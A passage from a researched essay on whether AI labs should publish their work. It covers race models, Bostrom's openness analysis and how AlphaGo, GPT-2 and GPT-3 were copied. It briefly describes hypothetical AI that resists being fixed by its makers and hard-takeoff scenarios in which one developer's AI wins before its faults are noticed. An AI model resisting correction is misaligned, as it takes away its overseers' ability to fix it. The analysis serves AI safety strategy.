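Alexander thought that Levy and the founders were wrong to worry about Dr. Evil rather than Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. He doubted that anyone would be able to control the first superintelligence, so even control by Dr. Evil would be better than he expected. He described a race between Dr. Amoral and Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him enough of a lead to finish testing. If he publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it, run it on his own supercomputer and finish while Dr. Good is still testing.

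Suppose Dr. Good is a year ahead of Dr. Amoral and needs six months for his tests. If he keeps his work secret, he finishes them six months before Dr. Amoral catches up. If he publishes all of it, and Dr. Amoral can use it at once, he finishes them six months after. The result is the same whether his lead came from one big invention or twenty small ones. According to the incremental argument, publishing any one of the twenty gives up little of the lead, but Dr. Good publishes all twenty and so loses the whole year.

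Alexander wrote that whether six months matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI moves slowly from below human level to above it, he argued, there will probably be many AIs of similar ability, and people can adjust them until they cooperate. The main worry is then who controls them, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense. In the earlier calculation, a six-month head start is worth a factor of 1.4 in a ten-year takeoff and 32 in a one-year takeoff. In the slower case, Dr. Amoral's AI is somewhat better than everybody else's for a while, and people have years to find its faults before it becomes very powerful. In the faster case, he may have won by the time anyone notices a fault.

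Like Yudkowsky, Alexander expected a hard takeoff partly because evolution had produced human intelligence quickly once simpler brains existed. He guessed that AI researchers might need only a few basic principles to build an AI as smart as a cow, and could then reach human level and beyond by simulating more neurons.

This guess partly undermines Alexander's case against publishing. If the difference between cow and human intelligence is mostly the number of neurons, someone who knows only the principles is still far from building a superintelligence, because simulating more neurons takes more computers. Dr. Amoral is dangerous partly because he already owns a supercomputer. In August 2026, Alexander conceded in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, that he had assumed AI would take the form of algorithms that could simply leak.

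The objection also depends on the control problem, the difficulty of building a powerful AI that does what its makers intend. If safety took no extra time, Dr. Good would lose nothing by publishing. Alexander compared AI to Google Maps, which still occasionally directed people off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can quietly fix its program, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being fixed, and testing it when it was only as intelligent as a cow might not show how it would behave later.

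Alexander then asked what kind of monopoly would be bad enough to justify the risk. If a company came to dominate an important market, competitors might overtake it, as Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft, or the government could break it up. A company could overpower the government only if its AI improved too fast for the government to respond. That would be a hard takeoff, so in Alexander's view the founders wanted openness as protection in the situation where giving everybody the research would be most dangerous.

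This is a good argument against the founders, but it depends on governments being willing and able to stop a slow accumulation of power. A government could also be the monopolist. Alexander pointed out that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, but that is one case, and the monopoly lasted four years.

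### Less open as AI gets closer

On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, emailed Musk about OpenAI. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counterarguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a court exhibit. Hassabis was hardly a neutral critic, since OpenAI was a new competitor that had just been hiring from the same small pool of researchers.

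Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within an hour. He agreed with Alexander that if AI took off very fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build an unsafe one. He concluded that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his email.

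Musk and Altman had told the public that wide access to AI was a safeguard, but this email presented publishing mainly as a way to hire people. The founders soon began to say some of this openly. In March a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed replying that this was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the reply, according to *OpenAI Email Archives*. Once it had 60 staff, OpenAI wrote on its website that it would keep nothing private for private benefit, but expected in the long term to create formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns. In 2019 it cited such concerns when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

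Sutskever's plan requires someone to recognize when AI is close. If progress is gradual, there may be no obvious moment to stop publishing, and if it ends in a hard takeoff, there may be little warning. OpenAI can't take back what it has already published.

In February 2016 Sutskever disagreed with Musk about how AI would arrive. Musk had written that he was surprised researchers were taking so long to figure out "concepts", which didn't sound very hard to him. In an email that OpenAI later released, Sutskever denied that "there is only one problem" between the field and full human-level AI. He said that besides concepts, researchers had to work out how a system can learn without labeled examples, apply what it has learned in one area to another, and keep learning throughout its life. He added that their results with language were still poor.

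This is the first step of the incremental argument, and Sutskever made it just after recommending future secrecy. But he didn't think the missing inventions were small. He wrote that the field lacked "key ideas", that top people produce them, and that large computer clusters were well worth having but less important. If AI needs several big ideas, each of which only a few people could have, a secret may last a long time even though no single idea is enough.

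By July 2017 he gave more weight to hardware. He told Musk and Brockman that neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas about AI, had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. He thought key ideas were still missing, but expected researchers to find them if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. A month earlier he had estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. He recommended that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". On this view, publishing an idea gives less away, because few readers have the machines to use it.

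### Bostrom on pausing and on balance

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) was the first long academic treatment of the question. *Global Policy* published a revised version in 2017. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He considered data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals and plans separately, because a laboratory can share some of these and keep the others secret. No laboratory was as open as it could be, since any of them could, for instance, install microphones and webcams so that outsiders could follow its research discussions.

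He thought almost any increase in openness was good in the near term, since ideas and software cost little to share and more people would benefit from them. He was less sure about the medium term, because a company that can't keep its inventions to itself may invest less in research. But it still has reasons to do research and publish it. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a short head start, and researchers prefer employers who let them publish, which was Sutskever's point about recruitment.

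His long-term concern was the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the leader needs six more months to build and test a method of control after the rest of its system is finished. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, it can't do so without letting a less careful developer pass. The leader would face the same problem if its safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

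Bostrom added that a large enough group of competitors will probably contain at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards. If each has an independent 10% chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 19% for two competitors, 65% for ten and 96% for thirty. Agreements among competitors could lower these figures, but he expected agreement to become harder as the number of competitors grew.

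A developer with a large lead can pause, but it might instead spend the extra months becoming more powerful, or wrongly believe that its system is already safe. Bostrom recognized that people deceive themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, because abilities are easier to check. He thought that outsiders with access to the system could correct this bias. They might also care more about safety than the developer's own staff. Outside scrutiny was the main safety benefit he saw in openness, though a developer can get much of that benefit by inviting in outside safety researchers, without publishing its algorithms.

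Bostrom doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all start from the same published code, their AIs may share a flaw and fail together. Even if the AIs did balance one another, they would not necessarily look after people. Bostrom observed that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived beside them.

Altman's idea also assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers. As a counterexample, Bostrom described a future in which anyone can cheaply engineer a destructive microorganism but protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. Each additional independent group with the technology makes it more likely that one of them releases the organism, however many of the others are good. This danger doesn't depend on a hard takeoff, so a slow takeoff answers much of Alexander's objection about Dr. Amoral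 but not Levy's question about Dr. Evil.

Despite these drawbacks, Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes a small group less likely to capture all the benefits of advanced AI. How much this should count depends partly on whose interests matter. For people alive today, wider sharing is attractive, and so is faster progress, because nearly 1% of them die each year and advanced AI might eventually save many. If future generations count equally, avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent them from existing matters much more than getting advanced AI a few years earlier. On that basis, he judged the closer race a disadvantage on balance.

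### Who gains when ideas are shared

Openness also affects who is likely to win. When everyone has the algorithms, the group with the most computing power has the advantage. Bostrom argued that this would favor people and institutions that were already wealthy and powerful, because money buys computers and governments can to some extent control them. A few people in one laboratory might discover a decisive algorithm, but he thought a single company was less likely to gain a comparable advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power, which is spread across many countries. Someone who trusts existing governments and institutions more than a lucky laboratory might therefore prefer openness. This reason for openness is almost the reverse of the founders' hope that it would distribute power evenly.

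But openness can also help small groups, because secrecy forces every developer to make all the necessary discoveries itself. Bostrom illustrated this in a footnote with a model that he called "too simple to be realistic". An AI requires k key ideas. Each researcher finds any given idea at a constant rate of r per year, as in the earlier model of rediscovery. Let p be the probability that one person working alone finds a given idea within y years, and q the probability that a group of n people working together does so. Then

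$$p = 1 - e^{-ry}, \qquad q = 1 - e^{-rny}$$

The lone researcher has all k ideas with probability p to the power k, and the group with probability q to the power k. The group's advantage is therefore

$$\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^k$$

If one person needs twenty years on average to find a given idea, a rate of 0.05 a year, then a lone researcher has a probability p of 0.22 of finding it within five years. The probability q that at least one member of a group of ten finds it in that time is 0.92.

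| Key ideas needed | Lone researcher's chance | Group's chance | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 92% | 4 times |
| 2 | 4.9% | 84% | 17 times |
| 5 | 0.05% | 65% | 1,200 times |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 42% | 1.5 million times |

The group does so much better because its members pool what they find. Ten people working separately and in secret also have a 92% chance that at least one of them finds a given idea. But the chance that at least one of them finds all five is only 0.5%, compared with 65% for the group.

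Openness makes just as large a difference in a race. Suppose a laboratory of ten researchers competes with ten researchers who each work alone. If the first four of five ideas are public, the laboratory has half of the researchers looking for the fifth, and so a 50% chance of finding it first. If everyone keeps every idea secret, the laboratory has a better than 98% chance of finding all five first. With two competitors, one twice the size of the other, the larger wins 67% of the time when only one idea is left to find and 82% of the time when each must find all five.

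If advanced AI depends on many inventions and each laboratory keeps all of its own secret, the largest laboratories gain the most. This reverses part of the incremental argument, because a large number of inventions makes a monopoly less likely only if the inventions spread, as Hanson had assumed they would.

The size of the advantage in the table depends on assuming that a group with four of the five ideas has nothing. In the earlier calculation with twenty inventions, each was useful without the others and cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.2. At the same rate of discovery, the group of ten would have about eighteen of those twenty after five years, and the lone researcher about four. The group would then be about thirteen times as efficient. That is a big lead, but a rich enough rival could make it up by buying more chips. Buying chips would not help a rival that lacked one of five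 indispensable ideas.

The advantage also depends on the deadline. With fifty years instead of five, the lone researcher has a 92% chance of finding each idea, and the group's advantage for five ideas falls from 1,200 times to 1.5 times. The model leaves out computing power and data. It treats all ideas as equally difficult, and finding one doesn't make the next easier to find. It also assumes that ten researchers find ideas exactly ten times as fast as one, with no duplicated work or time lost in meetings. Most importantly, it assumes that nothing leaks between groups that are trying to keep secrets, whether through job changes, conference gossip or study of a competitor's product.

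Bostrom drew no firm conclusion about who would benefit from openness. It favors those who can pay for hardware if hardware is the bottleneck, but it gives small groups a better chance of controlling the future if computers are already powerful enough and only one last idea is missing.

### Sharing some things and not others

Bostrom considered a policy much like Sutskever's, in which a laboratory starts open and closes later. Anything it publishes long before advanced AI arrives will probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little effect on the final race. But the policy gives up the founders' main reason for being open. If a laboratory can stop sharing when its research becomes valuable, its present openness doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom also noted that if opening up later is easier than closing down, a laboratory that starts closed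 keeps more of its options.

Other kinds of sharing looked better to him. Openness about safety techniques seemed clearly good, as long as it didn't give away too much else. If developers disclosed their goals and how they were governed, competitors might trust them more and feel less pressure to rush. He was less certain about disclosing capabilities, because information that helps governments and the public prepare might also intensify the race.

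In *Clopen AI*, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, argued that papers and data are more essential to research and safer to share than code. A neural network is hard to reproduce from a paper because so much depends on settings and equipment, but anyone with enough computing power could run the complete code for a general AI. She suggested that a developer could publish the part of its code that defines the AI's goal and withhold the part that makes the AI good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check whether the goal reflected society's values.

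That suggestion fits a system whose goal is written in readable code, but the behavior of a large language model comes mostly from its weights, which nobody can simply read. Neither Bostrom nor Krakovna listed trained weights as something separate to share or withhold. Yet publishing them also gives others much of the benefit of the hardware that Bostrom had expected to remain scarce.

### When rivals know where they stand

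Bostrom's worries about close races and about openness regarding capabilities drew on a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

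A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. They considered teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

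Here are the resulting chances of disaster for an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2:

| Number of teams | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With two teams and no information, each expects to win half the time. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, but the added risk of disaster cancels the gain, so both take full precautions. When each team knows its own capability, a weak team has less to lose and takes more risk. A team with a capability of 0.5 sets its safety at 0.25, while one at the maximum of 2 takes full precautions.

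When everybody knows everything, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, which is Bostrom's argument about pausing in its simplest form. At an enmity of 1, the second team considers losing as bad as a disaster, so it will drop all precautions if that lets it win. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. It takes full precautions only with a lead of 1 or more.

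Knowing rivals' capabilities can sometimes reduce the danger. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk for two teams is 78% if each knows only its own capability and 67% if each knows both, though it is lowest, at 50%, if they know neither. Adding teams usually raises the risk. But if capability matters a lot and teams know only their own, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

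The model also gives a reason to share technology, since Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing among the ways to reduce enmity. At lower levels of enmity, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If sharing halves the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and also halves enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Whether publishing makes a race more dangerous therefore depends on how much it reduces enmity and how much it helps rivals catch up, and nobody had measured either effect.

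*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* qualifies the finding about information, using a later model in which states race to deploy a dangerous military technology. States compete harder when they learn they are close and less when they learn they are far apart, so disclosure can raise or lower the risk. The paper also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

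The 2013 model is an extreme case, because the slightest lead in score decides everything. It assumes the first AI will be extremely powerful and the second team will gain nothing from its own work. A second team that could finish a similar system a few months later and still do well from it would have much less reason to drop its precautions.

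## Systems withheld and copied: Go programs, GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2016–2022

In 2013 nobody could say how long a second team would need to finish a similar AI system, but by 2022 there were several cases to measure. DeepMind kept the code of its Go programs private, and OpenAI withheld two language models, GPT-2 for nine months and GPT-3 indefinitely. Each time, other teams built something comparable roughly six months to two years after the original.

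### AlphaGo and its successors

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, far too many for a program to search. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it only had to explore the most promising lines of play. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in human experts' games and then by playing against itself.

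DeepMind was fairly open about how AlphaGo worked. It published a paper, and in June 2016 Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, explained the program to game programmers at a conference (Leiden University, 2016). But DeepMind did not release the code or the trained networks. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, estimate that releasing both would have cut the cost of reproducing DeepMind's results by several orders of magnitude.

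The Chinese company Tencent began developing its Go program Fine Art in March 2016, the month of the Lee match. Quartz's *Google's Alpha Go now has a serious game-playing rival* reports that Tencent tested it against professionals on an online Go platform from August. According to Synced (2017), Fine Art won about 90% of its games against national and world champions after February 14, 2017. In March it won the UEC Cup, a 30-entrant Japanese tournament for Go programs, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (2017).

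Fine Art therefore needed about eleven months to reach the level AlphaGo had shown against Lee. This comparison is based on games against people, because AlphaGo's developers declined an invitation to the tournament. AlphaGo had also improved since the Lee match. TechNode's *Tencent's Fine Art wins Computer Go UEC Cup* (2017) gives AlphaGo's record in early January as 60 wins and no losses, so Tencent had probably caught up with the 2016 version but not the 2017 one.

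Tanksley and Wunsch write that attempts to replicate the original AlphaGo failed because few people could get hundreds of thousands of games between masters. They overlook Tencent's Fine Art, but its success fits their explanation, because Tencent had a supply of games that most readers of DeepMind's paper lacked. The company owned the platform on which Fine Art played professionals, and its vice president Yao Xing attributed the program's strength to constant play against some of the world's best players.

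AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, removed that obstacle. It learned only from games against itself and became much stronger than AlphaGo after 40 days of training. By the end of the year volunteers had written open versions for Go (Leela Zero) and for chess (Leela Chess Zero). But *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that Leela's code came without trained weights, so the volunteers had to compute them. In the chess project, people ran games on their own computers and sent the results to a central server. After tens of thousands of games, the server trained a new network, which replaced the old one if it played better.

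DeepMind's general program AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours on the company's hardware. Leela Chess Zero beat its first human grandmaster in April 2018 but did not draw level with the best conventional chess programs until February 2019.

Facebook built a strong Go program faster by using more computing power. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that the program, ELF OpenGo, trained for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most developers use for training. It beat top professionals 20–0, and Facebook released it in May 2018.

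| Copy | Original | Date of matching result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art (Tencent) | AlphaGo, March 2016 | February 2017 | 11 months |
| ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | May 2018 | 7 months |
| Leela Chess Zero (volunteers) | AlphaZero, December 2017 | February 2019 | 14 months |

Yann LeCun has used AlphaGo as an example of how briefly an advantage lasts. One version of the claim is that others reproduced it within three months, which is true of the code, but a program of equal strength took two to four times as long. Three months after the Lee match, Fine Art had not yet played a professional online. Three months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, the volunteers had working code but were still computing the weights.

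DeepMind also kept improving its programs. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, published in December 2017, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

Later copies needed much less computation than the first ones. Leela Zero sped up its training with data from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. KataGo used at most 570 GPU-days, compared with 28,000 for ELF OpenGo, a reduction of about 50 times in roughly a year. Most of that reduction came from better methods, and the people who found them had a published system to improve on.

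### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) that had learned to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to concern that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing.

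OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and release GPT-2, but said that withholding it would limit how many organizations could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

#### Two student copies

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the first to try to make a full-size copy of GPT-2. He had taught himself machine learning and had never worked with this kind of network. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800, mostly in April and May. Google lent him the chips for free through a program for researchers. He announced that he would publish the model on July 1 unless someone convinced him not to.

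OpenAI staff talked with Leahy for an hour without changing his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then persuaded him. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) quotes Leahy's explanation that "this isn't just about GPT2". He wrote that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then.

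His copy also turned out to be bad. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives these results:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.7 | 43.8 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 8.6 | 109.5 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news text) | 36.5 | 202.3 |

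Leahy thought his model wrote worse text than the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he blamed differences in the training setup. OpenAI's paper left out several settings, such as how the size of each adjustment to the weights changed during training. He had also used a different rule for adjusting them, because the original didn't fit in his chips' memory.

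Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better, though they had no experience in language modeling either. In August 2019 they and their colleagues published the weights of a full-size copy, described in *OpenGPT-2*, with perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Google again provided the computing time, which they valued at about $50,000. OpenAI hadn't said exactly how it filtered its web pages, so they rebuilt the data set from links posted on Reddit. They wrote to OpenAI several times for details, without success.

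Unlike Leahy, the Brown students started with code that already worked at that scale. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings. Two attempts can't settle much, but they suggest that tested code and settings were worth more than the ideas in the paper, which Leahy also had. The $50,000 figure also understates the real cost of the copy, since Grover's developers had paid for the difficult engineering.

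A public copy of GPT-2 took six months to appear, but other groups had copied it privately sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) says that the company had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a full-size model. For part of those six months, then, the public lacked GPT-2 because several groups chose to withhold their copies, and this ended when a single group disagreed and released its own.

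#### What OpenAI concluded

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* (2019) also cites a survey in which readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further to produce extremist propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on. Other developers had released larger models by then, so continuing to withhold this one would have achieved little.

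*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) was OpenAI's longer assessment of the staged release of GPT-2. Once the company had described the model and released smaller versions, motivated people could rebuild the larger ones. Solaiman and colleagues judged that the staged release mainly affected attackers with low or moderate skills. They had looked for signs of misuse on public forums, but these forums reveal little about what a government agency is doing.

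Solaiman and colleagues also admitted that before the announcement OpenAI hadn't known whether or how soon other laboratories would build similar systems. Afterwards it mostly couldn't find out how far the copying had gone. Like Fermi and Joliot in 1939, it didn't know how many rivals it had. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories set up ways to tell one another about unpublished work.

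Cohen thought the delay did more harm than good. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for identifying machine-written text. OpenAI had partly addressed this problem in May by publishing a large collection of text from all four versions of GPT-2, which researchers could use to build detectors. But they couldn't test how well a detector worked when someone adapted the full model to evade it.

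Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later compared the decision to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Willison (2024) quotes Clark's essay in *GPT-2 five years later* and adds that training a GPT-2-class model now costs about $20. That figure is for the smallest version, which OpenAI had released on the first day. Training it took 90 minutes on eight chips, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024).

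### When publication helps misuse more than protection

Many of OpenAI's critics borrowed their arguments from computer security. If someone finds a flaw in a program, attackers will probably find it too, and publishing the flaw gets it fixed. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that this reasoning is often sound for software but often fails for AI.

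How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". Suppose that 95% of hostile state agencies could apply a published method, but 80% would have discovered it themselves. Publication then helps 15% of them. If 60% of skilled criminals could apply it and only 5% could have discovered it, publication helps 55%. Amateurs who can't apply the method gain nothing. Attackers gain most when they can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

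Each part of a publication helps different people. A new idea helps strong researchers who had almost reached it, and code helps weaker ones who couldn't have written it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

Defenders benefit from publication if a remedy exists and is cheap to distribute. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and install it over the internet. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Defenders gain even less in nuclear engineering. In the 1960s, a centrifuge design would have helped India or Pakistan make a bomb, but not build better bunkers.

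Shevlane and Dafoe thought that the weaknesses AI exploits are often hard to fix, like those in locks, whereas software can be patched more easily. Criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone and get money sent to them. They exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detectors help, but an attacker with access to one can test outputs against it and keep those it misses. Grover's developers found that text selected this way was harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many new examples.

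They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and faster science, so they were not judging openness as a whole. As far as OpenAI could see by the end of 2019, the release of GPT-2 had not confirmed the concern about security.

Shevlane and Dafoe's response to a common excuse for publishing is more relevant to the incremental argument. Researchers often say that their paper does no harm because it adds little to what is already public, or because another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe said that researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each laboratory can truthfully say that its own paper adds little, even though the papers together reveal everything. Scott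 Alexander's Dr. Good loses his lead in the same way.

This standard is demanding, though, because a laboratory that stays silent while others publish gives up the credit and does little to make anyone safer. With GPT-2, the restraint of more than five groups delayed release by a few months.

### How GPT-3-like models spread

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The paper described the network's design and the training settings. OpenAI withheld the weights and let customers use the model through a programming interface.

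Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) investigated what happened next. It covered nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a similar design and at least $10^{23}$ operations of training compute. The other two were clearly weaker. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted about 30 experts, but many of his figures are rough estimates whose ranges span a factor of ten.

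| Event | Date | Time after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind has a better model, Gopher | December 2020 | 7 months |
| Meta shares an equally good model, OPT-175B, with approved researchers | May 2022 | 23 months |
| Anyone can download a clearly better model | Not by mid-November 2022 | More than 29 months |

OPT-175B was a deliberate replication of GPT-3. It was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 tests, just within Cottier's limit for "equally good". He knew of only one other deliberate attempt, by the volunteer research group EleutherAI, and it had not succeeded. The third row is his judgment, held with 90% confidence.

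#### Money, skill and published detail

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by finding experienced people. He estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, with a plausible range of $15 million to $130 million. Meta spent about $6 million two years later. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Better public software and know-how also helped, so catching up was cheaper for a rival that could wait.

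For a typical project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Money could partly replace skill. Cottier thought that with a compute budget of about $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to reproduce GPT-3. A team with about $10 million had room for mistakes and might need only four people with two years of relevant experience between them. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a technology company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one.

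Published details were worth less. Cottier estimated that knowing all the training settings saved a copier about 8% of its compute, roughly half the 17% or so saved by having one of the twenty inventions in the earlier example. EleutherAI saved about a month by adopting GPT-3's settings, but lost about two months because nobody had released suitable training code. The lack of code delayed Meta, which had more staff, by only about two weeks. These estimates apply to teams that already knew the method, since the papers on GPT-3 and the transformer were public.

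#### Knowing that it works

DeepMind and Google had enough money, skill and data to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. According to Cottier, they hadn't realized how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they get larger. Once GPT-3 had shown this, they built their own.

Suppose a large language model costs $49 million to develop and a successful one would be worth $200 million. The project makes sense only if its chance of success is above about 25%. A laboratory that puts the chance at 10% will leave the idea alone for years, even if several of its researchers propose it. After a competitor demonstrates a working model, the same laboratory might put the chance at 90% and start the next day, without having learned any technical details.

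A demonstration also helps a team while it is copying a system. If its first attempt fails, the team knows the fault is in its own work and keeps looking for it. Leahy could tell that something was wrong with his copy of GPT-2 because OpenAI had published the original's scores, and he soon thought he had found the causes. Someone building the first such system might have concluded from the same poor results that the approach didn't work.

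Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities above every other factor that sped up its spread. A company can hardly keep those abilities secret if it wants to sell the product. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier findings on how language models improve with size, another developer would have taken about six months (range 1 to 18) to discover one or the other.

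#### The routes

Cottier distinguished four routes by which a model or method can reach others:

- **Open publication:** the developer releases it, or lets someone else do so.
- **Replication:** another team trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets within 2% of the original's performance.
- **Incremental research:** a team makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
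- **Multiple discovery:** two teams arrive at the same thing independently.

Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) finds that until May 2022, most organizations with the weights of a GPT-3-like model had got them through incremental research, by building their own variants. None of them made the weights widely available. Meta then replicated GPT-3 and shared the result, which gave more people access than all the earlier projects combined. Running a model is also far cheaper than developing one. Cottier estimated that someone with the weights of BLOOM, an openly downloadable model of similar size, could generate 150 million words in a day for $240 of computing time.

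He found little sign of multiple discovery, because the developers who came after OpenAI were mostly reacting to GPT-3. This is awkward for anyone who defends the incremental view with Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions. But it doesn't show that independent discovery was unlikely, because OpenAI published too early for us to see whether others would have made the same discovery on their own.

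Models also spread through what Cottier called a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of data sets, smaller models and software tools made the next model easier to build. The Brown students' use of Grover's code is an earlier example. Withholding only a model's weights does not stop this process.

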